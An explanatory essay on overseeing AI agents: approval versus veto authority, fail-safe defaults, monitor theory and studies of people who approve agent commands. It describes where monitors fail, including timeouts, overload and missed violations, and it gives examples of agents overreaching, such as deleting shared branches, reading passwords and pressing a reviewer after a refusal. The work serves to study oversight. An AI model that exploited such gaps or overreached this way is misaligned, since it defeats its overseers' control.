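The controller can close the valve either by cutting power or by sending it. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* illustrates the first arrangement, called de-energise-to-trip. A powered control valve supplies the air that holds the shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the shutdown valve when the controller cuts the power. A severed cable or a failed controller has the same effect. In an energise-to-trip system, the controller has to send power to close the valve, so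 a severed cable leaves it open. By the test of silence, the de-energise-to-trip controller has approval authority, because the flow continues only while it sends power, and the energise-to-trip controller has a veto, because the flow continues until it does.

A device is fail-safe if it goes to its safe state when it loses power or signal. The drawback, Lundteigen notes, is that a fault in the safety equipment alone may stop the plant. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) calls this a spurious trip and contrasts it with failure on demand, where the system doesn't act in a real emergency. A spurious trip is like a false alarm and a failure on demand is like a miss, and the same change can make one less likely and the other more likely. In Ye's example, two valves sit one after the other in a pipe, and either can stop the flow. The second valve makes failure on demand less likely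 but doubles the rate of spurious closures.

Spurious trips can make a plant less safe as well as less productive. Ye warns that operators who stop trusting a safety function may bypass it, and that every needless shutdown requires a restart, during which people can make new mistakes. A standard for the process industry requires designers to state the highest spurious trip rate they will accept, but Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore this and concentrate on the risk that a safety function will fail when needed. The Codex users who switched off their protections to avoid prompts also bypassed a safeguard that interrupted them too often. A target for catching harmful actions should therefore come with a limit on false alarms.

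Lundteigen's lowest class of reliability allows a safety function to fail in fewer than one in ten emergencies, and the highest in fewer than one in 10,000. The overseer in the worked example fails in 14 cases out of 50, or 28%, when it has a veto. Under strict approval it fails in 8%, which just meets the limit for the lowest class. The comparison is loose, because these limits are for equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, but an overseer with a 90% catch rate is plainly not reliable by the standards of a chemical plant.

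A fail-safe default protects against silence but not against every fault. *Energise to trip?*, by Foord and Howard, reproduces failure data in which fluid passing through the valve accounts for 60% of valve failures and sticking accounts for 20%. A spring may not help with either. A controller can also freeze while it is still sending the signal that keeps the plant running. Engineers therefore add a watchdog, a separate component that checks whether the controller is still responding in time. An AI overseer that renews an agent's permission automatically could also freeze while still sending renewals, and the agent would carry on without anyone deciding whether it should.

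Some faults in safety equipment stay hidden until an emergency. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the chance of such a fault grows with time. Engineers therefore test the equipment at intervals. If a single device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per day and engineers test it every T days, it is out of action about λT/2 of the time, provided that λT is small and repairs are quick. If a reviewing model with a veto drops out unnoticed once in 100 days on average, it is therefore absent about 5% of the time with a test every ten days, and about 0.5% with a daily test. The test could be a harmless imitation of a forbidden command.

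As with the F-16, stopping is not always the safe state. Lundteigen notes that a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running and that some chemical reactions must finish to prevent a runaway. An airbag's safe state is to inflate, but inflating at the wrong moment can make the driver lose control. Where designers can't make a device fail-safe, they provide backup power or another means of communication. Foord and Howard conclude that the choice between the two arrangements is less clear than it looks. Energise-to-trip systems can work, but they are more complex and leave more room for mistakes.

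Process engineers also distinguish trips from permissives, which are conditions that must hold before something may start. HSE describes two corresponding jobs of a safety function, which are to prevent a hazard from starting and to detect its onset and end it. The railway signalling system Lundteigen describes does both. A central office can request a train movement but can't overrule the signalling system, which first checks that the track ahead is clear, the switches are in position and any level crossing is protected. Without a green signal, the train should wait. If it passes a red signal or doesn't slow down for one ahead, onboard equipment applies the emergency brake.

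A permissive must be satisfied before a machine can start, while a trip stops a machine that is already running, so each needs its own default for when no signal arrives. A badly designed start check that lets the machine start when the sensor is dead, for example, is only a veto, because the machine can start without its approval. AI agents may need both, since a plan that was safe to begin may become unsafe halfway through.

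### Timeouts, crashes and overload

A software overseer usually fails to respond because it has crashed, run out of time or received more requests than it can handle. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, an operator can have a separate service review requests to create, change or delete something. As Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains, a setting determines what happens if that service crashes or doesn't answer in time. "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it through. The service therefore has approval authority under "Fail" and veto authority under "Ignore", although it reviews the requests it does examine in the same way under both settings.

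The default setting is "Fail". KEDA, an add-on to Kubernetes, defaults to "Ignore" in version 2.13, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation. An operator who runs both may have opposite settings on the same machines without having chosen either.

Requiring strict approval can also block repairs to the approval system itself. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* describes an outage in which a reviewing service was down and the system rejected every change that needed its approval, including restarting the service. Kubernetes' guidance warns that two reviewers that check each other's programs can get stuck in the same way if both go down. It recommends exempting the reviewer's own programs from review. This works, but it leaves a small area where actions run unexamined, so someone has to protect that area by other means.

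Kubernetes also recommends a compromise for services that amend requests, for example by filling in missing settings. The operator lets requests through when one of these services is down, then has a later check reject any finished request that breaks the rules. Work can continue during the outage, and the final check still has approval authority.

Overload has different effects under veto and approval authority. An overseer that can examine 100 requests an hour but receives 125 can examine 80% of them, as in the worked example. If it has a veto with a short time limit, 25 actions an hour run unexamined and the queue doesn't grow. If it has approval authority, the queue grows by 25 requests an hour and reaches 200 after eight hours, which is two hours' work. The people waiting then have a reason to press for quicker answers, and the easiest way for the overseer to give them is to approve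 requests out of habit.

Overload is also likely to come during an emergency. When several machines fail, Kubernetes updates the records of every program on them so that it can send traffic elsewhere. If those updates need review, the surge may slow the reviewer or make it time out, which delays the recovery. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to exempt from review the changes that the system makes in response to unavoidable incidents. In the break-even rule, D rises sharply in an emergency, so a default chosen for normal conditions may be wrong.

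An AI reviewer can reach its token limit before it gives an answer. dotCMS, a software company that used GPT-5.5 to review its code changes, found that about 43% of the reviews ended with no output. A single limit covered both the model's reasoning and its answer, and sometimes the reasoning used all of it. The company raised the limit from 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) to 8,000, had the system retry once, and made a missing review appear as a failed check. If complicated changes need more reasoning, the missing reviews may have been the ones that mattered most. In that case, p is higher among the unexamined actions than among the rest, which favours holding them.

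The agent also needs to know whether the reviewer refused or didn't respond. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewing model in Codex, describes separate messages for the two cases and says the agent is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Asking again is reasonable after a timeout, but after a refusal it may amount to pressing the reviewer until it says yes. Operators also need to record timeouts and refusals separately, because counting timeouts as refusals would make the reviewer look stricter than it is.

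Even a deliberately chosen default may not be the one in force. A customer told Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, that a reviewing service set to "Ignore" still caused an error when it timed out. The operator had tried to set up a veto and, at least for timeouts, got approval authority. The opposite mistake would be harder to notice, because the actions would run as usual. An operator can check which default applies by sending a request to a test system with the reviewer switched off, then another with the reviewer running but never answering.

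## What a power to block can and cannot guarantee

Approval and veto authority are both powers to stop actions, so even an overseer that never crashed, fell behind or misjudged an action could not guarantee that a task gets finished. Suppose a user asks an agent to move customer records to a new database without losing any. An overseer can protect the records by blocking dangerous steps, but it cannot complete the move that way.

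Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems watch a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that any monitor that works this way can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as an agent deleting a remote branch without permission. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the agent answering every customer. "Safety" in this technical sense needn't involve danger, so a ban on semicolons in the agent's code would also be a safety property.

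The exact definitions depend on whether a run can still recover. Let P be the set of runs that obey the rule. P is a safety property if every run σ outside it has a point of no return, after which no continuation τ can help:

if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ

σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run σ. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning s has some continuation τ with sτ ∈ P, so no run ever reaches a point after which P can no longer be satisfied.

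A monitor can halt an agent just before it irreversibly deletes a branch. But even after a customer has waited a week for an answer, the agent could still give one at its next step, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it for failing to answer. Halting the agent would ensure that the customer never got an answer.

Some rules can't be checked against a single run. For example, whether an agent's public report gives away a secret salary depends on whether the report would have changed if the salary had been different. A monitor sees only what actually happened, so it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on publishing anything after reading the salary file.

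Setting a deadline does not let a monitor guarantee that a customer gets an answer. "Every customer gets an answer within 100 steps" is a safety property, because a violation becomes irreversible at a definite step. A monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the 100-step limit, but the customer still has no answer. Schneider's monitor cannot enforce a deadline in minutes at all, because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

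*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The paper gives two safety properties as examples. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because it can neither make the delivery nor stop time from passing.

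That distinction also matters for approval and veto. Schneider's monitor always checks each step in time to stop it, so the theorem applies equally to both. But if an action can finish before a veto holder answers, the veto holder can only observe it. A short veto window therefore reduces the number of rules an overseer can enforce, while approval authority lets the overseer prevent every action it covers.

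### Monitors that can edit

In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. They can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to halting can't.

Suppose a shop's agent must never leave a customer charged for an order it hasn't placed. A halting monitor has to treat the charge as a violation, because the agent might stop immediately afterwards. It would therefore block every sale in which the charge comes first. An editing monitor can hold back the charge until the agent places the order and then release both, so the customer is never charged if the agent doesn't place the order.

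This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the action. An agent that needs a payment number before it can place an order will wait forever. Basin and colleagues object that it is unclear how edit automata would interact in general with the systems they monitor, although a later model by Ligatti and Reddy represents requests and their results explicitly.

Inserting actions also requires the monitor to be able to do part of the job. Auto GCAS can fly a recovery maneuver, but few reviewing models could take over a half-finished database migration.

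### Supervisors that can only disable

Control engineers had studied a similar limit in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, modelled factories and other systems as sequences of events. Their supervisor watches the sequence and can disable some events but never cause one. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the word "supervisor" was meant to distinguish this role from that of a controller, which conventionally forces things to happen. They add that engineers can also represent forcing within the theory.

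The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. The database move, for example, has five events, and the supervisor can disable all of them except a crash.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| **Ready, no backup** | *back up* → ready with backup; *start* → moving without backup |
| **Ready with backup** | *start* → moving with backup |
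| **Moving without backup** | *finish* → done; *crash* → records lost |
| **Moving with backup** | *finish* → done; *crash* → recoverable damage |
| **Recoverable damage** | *restore* → ready with backup |

The designer wants to rule out only the state in which the records are lost. But the supervisor can't disable the crash that leads to it, so it has to disable the earlier step, *start*, until the agent has made a backup.

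Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition expresses this in general. Let L be the set of all sequences the system can produce, K the set the designer finds acceptable (including every beginning of an acceptable sequence), and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can confine the system to exactly K if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable sequence, the resulting sequence must also be acceptable. The designer's first version of K fails this test because it includes *start* without a backup, and the records are lost if a crash follows. The condition holds once the designer removes every sequence that starts the move without a backup.

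The resulting supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning any supervisor that allowed more would break the rule. The concept is needed because a supervisor can often satisfy a rule trivially by disabling everything it can. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, explains that the union of two controllable sets is always controllable, so there is a single largest controllable set inside K, although it may be empty. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose between supervisors that are each as lenient as possible in a different way.

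Even this supervisor blocks some harmless work. An agent that started without a backup and finished without a crash would have broken no rule, but the supervisor can't rule out a crash in advance.

### When nothing is left to do

Now suppose the company adds a rule against copying customer records, and a backup counts as a copy. The supervisor has to disable both *back up* and *start*, the only two events possible at the beginning. This leaves the agent in deadlock, where it breaks no rule but can't do anything.

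To avoid this, Ramadge and Wonham mark the states that count as completed work and look for a nonblocking supervisor, one that always leaves some path to a marked state. No such supervisor exists for the database move when both rules are in force, and a designer can find this out by calculation before the agent stalls. The designer has to check the rules together, because two supervisors that each allow the work to be finished can prevent it when combined.

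If a backup can fail without the supervisor's knowledge, the supervisor can't distinguish a good backup from a failed one. To be sure of protecting the records, it has to block the move in both cases. Wonham and colleagues note that when observation is partial like this, there may no longer be a single most permissive supervisor.

A nonblocking supervisor guarantees only that the work can still finish. The agent might make the backup and never start the move, or crash and restore indefinitely. An overseer with approval authority can't prevent this either, because it can approve only what the agent proposes. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller is allowed only to provide the service. The monitor can block every other action, but the seller can still do nothing.

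Blocking more actions never breaks a safety property, and a monitor that blocks every action enforces all of them. But even rare false alarms add up over a long job. If a reviewer wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a job with 100 reviewed actions has only a 37% chance of avoiding a wrongful stop. How much a wrongful stop matters depends partly on whether the agent can find another acceptable way to continue.

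Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before each action can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because some forbidden actions silently corrupt records and make the task unrecoverable. Requiring the agent in the database example to take a backup first also helps it, since it can then try again after a crash.

### Six small refunds

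An overseer that judges each action separately cannot enforce every rule that is enforceable in principle. Suppose a shop lets its support agent refund a customer up to $100 in total without a manager's approval. A customer asks for $240, and the agent issues six refunds of $40. An overseer that compares each request with the limit approves all six. Judging each request more carefully wouldn't help, because the sixth may look exactly like a legitimate first request.

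The rule that no customer may receive more than $100 in total without a manager's approval is still a safety property, and the agent would break it with the third refund. To detect this, the overseer has to keep state, meaning information it carries from one decision to the next. Here the state is a running total T of each customer's refunds. The overseer allows a refund of r dollars if T + r ≤ 100, and then adds r to T. The third refund would bring the total to $120, so the overseer sends that request to a manager.

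The memory required can be small. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses checks that have finite memory and a separate counter for each item, such as a customer. If refunds are in whole dollars, each counter in the example needs only the 101 values from 0 to 100. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file needs only a record of whether the agent has read one.

Deciding what to count is harder. A customer with two accounts may have two totals. If the limit applies to any 30-day period, the overseer needs the date and amount of each recent refund, because a single total doesn't show which refunds are too old to count. If two requests arrive together, the overseer may approve both against the same old total unless it updates the total as soon as it approves the first.

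An overseer with approval authority over every refund can use its own approvals to calculate an upper limit on the total refunded. An overseer with only veto authority can't, because refunds it misses still go through. If it misses two $40 refunds during an outage, its total will be $80 too low, and it may allow later refunds that it should have stopped. It therefore also needs a reliable record from the payment system.

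Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy software misses such sequences because it decides each request independently. An agent may have permission to read confidential material and to send messages outside the company, but doing both in that order can leak the material. Tallam also proposes six responses besides allowing and denying: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For the third refund, an overseer could escalate to a manager or reduce the amount to $20. Reducing the amount goes beyond a veto because the overseer changes the action.

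Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) point out in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that even a refund within the limit may need a manager, for instance because the agent isn't confident enough in its decision. A running total would not catch such cases.

### Rules that someone has to write

Researchers have begun to build these ideas into software for AI agents. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes several earlier systems, including Progent (2025), which limits an agent's tools according to its task, and AgentSpec, which checks each action against rules that an operator can customise. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that such monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps.

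*VIGIL* (2026) checks each action against the whole run so far, so an operator can require a particular check before a particular action. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies Ramadge and Wonham's theory directly. It treats an agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable events and derives the most permissive supervisor that is both safe and nonblocking. The number of combined states is likely to be an obstacle, since Wonham and colleagues calculate that even ten machines with five states each have about ten million.

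The more basic objection is that all this requires a precise rule. Ramadge and Wonham took the desired behaviour as given and said they had not addressed how to obtain it. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one, and an agent with command-line access has a great many. The policy in *Tether*'s (2026) experiments has 24 rules and numerous exemptions. Because such policies are easy to get wrong, the system prompts a language model to either prove that the policy has the intended effect or find a counterexample. Software then checks any proof and rejects faulty ones, but someone still has to state the intended effect correctly.

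For the branches, the rule would be to delete only what the user asked the agent to delete. Nobody can list in advance everything that counts as asking, which is a good reason to use a language model as the reviewer. But the theory's guarantees then don't apply. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to stop every violation and nothing else. OpenAI's reviewer catches about 90% of violations and has a false alarm rate of about 1%, so it meets neither requirement. The theory also requires a monitor to give a fixed answer for each history, while a language model may give different answers to the same request.

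This objection means the theorems can't prove a reviewing model safe, but the limits they establish still hold. Those limits depend on what the overseer can do, however it makes its decisions. A reviewer that can only block can't make an agent finish a job, even if its judgement is excellent. It may have better information than Schneider's monitor, since it could read the agent's plan or predict its next steps, and Schneider left open how much such information would add. A prediction could help it stop a harmful sequence earlier, but it still couldn't do the work that an agent leaves undone.

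Designers can use precise rules for part of the job. Ordinary code can track refund totals, while a model judges whether the user asked for a deletion. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* derives its rules from the conversation, so software could enforce an instruction such as "don't email anyone until I've checked the draft" for the rest of the session. The software may still misread the instruction when it writes the rule.

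Kaul and colleagues combine the verdicts of several sets of rules and apply the most restrictive one. A lenient verdict therefore can't override a refusal based on the refund total. But each added rule can only remove permitted actions, so designers also need to test whether the agent can still finish ordinary jobs.

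## How people fail as approvers

The overseer in the worked example caught 90% of the harmful actions it examined. People who approve machine actions have usually done worse in experiments, even when they were experts, could see the evidence and knew the machine could be wrong.

### Pilots who had to consent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while air traffic control sent them instructions called clearances. The automation proposed how to follow each clearance but needed the pilot's consent. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in.

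Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. A goal conflict is a fault in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an odd way.

In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots often missed conflicts and so consented to actions they should have stopped. They missed more conflicts under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

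*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. That makes sense if the aircraft will land in the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots tend to check the displays for the change they expect, so they often don't notice the deletion. Similarly, an AI agent might delete shared branches when the user meant only local ones.

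People can look in the right place and still miss an error. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error didn't notice the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Another study tested a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them started troubleshooting the autopilot.

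Distrust of the automation did not protect the pilots either, because a suspicious pilot still has to know what to look for. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) links poor detection to both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation.

In an earlier survey of 206 airline pilots, Olson and Sarter nevertheless found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task mattered little. This shift is understandable, since time pressure also made consent less effective in the experiment. But 78.2% of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point, and pilots can feel in control of an action they have misunderstood.

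### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions instead of checking them. It can cause omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where people follow the system without checking it or despite evidence that it is wrong. A user who approves an agent's harmful command without examining it makes a commission error.

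In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) calls the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Those students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

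The session included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

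Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. But they added little protection when the aid was wrong, which is when an approver needs to help. They followed most of its wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

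Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

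Skitka tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "verify" on every instruction made no difference, and telling students that they must check each instruction didn't reliably help. A lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. A line on a permission prompt reminding users to read carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

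Holding professional pilots accountable for the outcome also did not significantly change their performance in a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

Newer research suggests that the size of the bias depends heavily on who the participants are and what they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did work like their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public, and reports rates of 9.0% in one sample and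 3.9% in the other, far below the 65% among Skitka's students. The paper measured only commission errors.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. Permission prompts create a similar imbalance, because approving a command takes one keystroke while checking it may mean opening several files. Evidence on time pressure is less consistent, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

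### Approving an agent's commands

Pilots in the consent experiment had eight descents to think about, while a user of a coding agent may face hundreds of permission prompts in a session. Users can then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a long run of approvals may reflect only habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, even though it can look like growing trust in the agent.

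Many users have stopped answering the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered practically any command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

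Users who still answer approval prompts approve 97% of them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But if only one command in 200 is harmful, users who reject 3% may be rejecting too many, or rejecting some for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic's test planted one dangerous command in each session to measure more directly whether people stop the right commands. The 1,053 testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Nothing dangerous could run because the test changed only the text of the prompt. The table compares their answers with the reviewing model's.

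| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the model would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. The testers stopped 13.6% of all the commands but only about 5% of those the model missed (6 of 116). Some of the commands the model missed may have been hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

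The survey's finding about crowd workers suggests that programmers would take more care with their own projects than the testers did. In a study environment, a command to wipe a database might not have alarmed them much.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users had something to lose. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the reviewer.

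The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on. Low stakes can't easily explain the drop, because the stakes were the same throughout. Fatigue may explain it, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic's account also doesn't give the rate at which testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether testers who saw the planted command later were worse at recognising danger or only more inclined to approve.

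Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main problem. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, and resting between prompts would not fix that.

### The approval game

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The players knew they were looking for threats, but on average they still missed about one in three.

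About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones and had no warning. Much of the difference between 13.6% and two-thirds may therefore come from whether people expected danger. Real work is closer to the testers' situation, since most commands are harmless and the bad ones come without warning. The comparison is loose because the game also had different commands, a time limit and a score.

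Players expected danger but still failed to recognise some of it. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, for example by reading stored passwords. They did worst on "npm run analyze", a routine-looking command that runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

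Players also blocked safe commands. In 45% of cases, they blocked a routine command that clears old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the players who caught every threat had blocked every command.

### Fewer prompts

If attention runs out, sending people fewer requests might make them safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, C, then becomes less reliable with each further one. After ℓ requests its reliability is

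r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C set at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, half after 50 requests, and 20% from the 65th request onward. Turan applied this model to 125 actions, most of them difficult to judge. When the reviewer received all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the 64% that looked riskiest and let the rest run, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

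Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Unlike a reviewer who starts out perfect, Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. If attention is poor from the beginning, removing approval prompts preserves less of it, and every dangerous action that skips review still goes through.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending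 money or deleting something.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed each action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the agent acted, and they then tended to say yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

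The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless. Some participants may also have been happy with actions they hadn't asked for. Still, people with fewer prompts to answer did not examine them closely enough to make up for the smaller number.

### Commands and plans

Since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, it is tempting to conclude that people examine plans about 13 times as carefully. But a plan contains many steps and so offers more to object to. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, a plan with 16 steps would draw at least one objection about 39% of the time:

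1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

So the size of the plan could account for the whole difference. Rejection also means something different for a plan, because a user may send one back to get a design they prefer while changes are still easy. Anthropic could find out whether users catch more dangerous steps in plans by planting some there, but it has not done so.

Single commands may be too small a unit for people to approve, because a violation can span several of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

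Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first prompt briefly described the next action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but also stated their combined consequence in a sentence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

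| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| **Exact details** | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| **Instructions and full log** | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| **Combined consequence** | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Volunteers with more information refused more requests of both kinds, but they also became better at telling them apart. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the combined consequence. Most of the improvement came from the additional information. The last version's estimated 7.9-point advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the interval includes zero. The better prompts also took longer to read, with a median of 33 seconds for the combined consequence and 16 for the short description.

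Most products provide much less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that a typical approval prompt shows the raw command on a single line. It also describes products, such as the coding agent Devin, that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. The user then makes fewer, more meaningful decisions, but the agent may later depart from the plan.

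People can also be asked to approve too much at once, and their approval of a finished job can be as superficial as their approval of a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail. When a defect caused no visible failure, they often missed it and remained confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

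Confirming actions at chosen points during a task may suit people better than confirming only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared the two approaches with 48 participants. They finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. Those figures don't measure how many harmful actions a user would stop.

Olson and Sarter's two kinds of conflict suggest which problems a user can catch by reviewing a plan and which require reviewing the exact command. A plan shows what the agent intends, so a user can spot a goal conflict, such as a proposal to delete branches from the shared server. The plan would not show that the agent's pattern for selecting old branches also matches one a colleague is still using. This is an implementation conflict, the kind the pilots found hardest to detect, and someone can find it only by comparing the exact command with the list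 of branches.

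## How people fail when they can only step in

Someone who holds only a veto has to notice that a decision is needed and then make it while the work continues, whereas a user who must approve each command at least knows when a decision is due.

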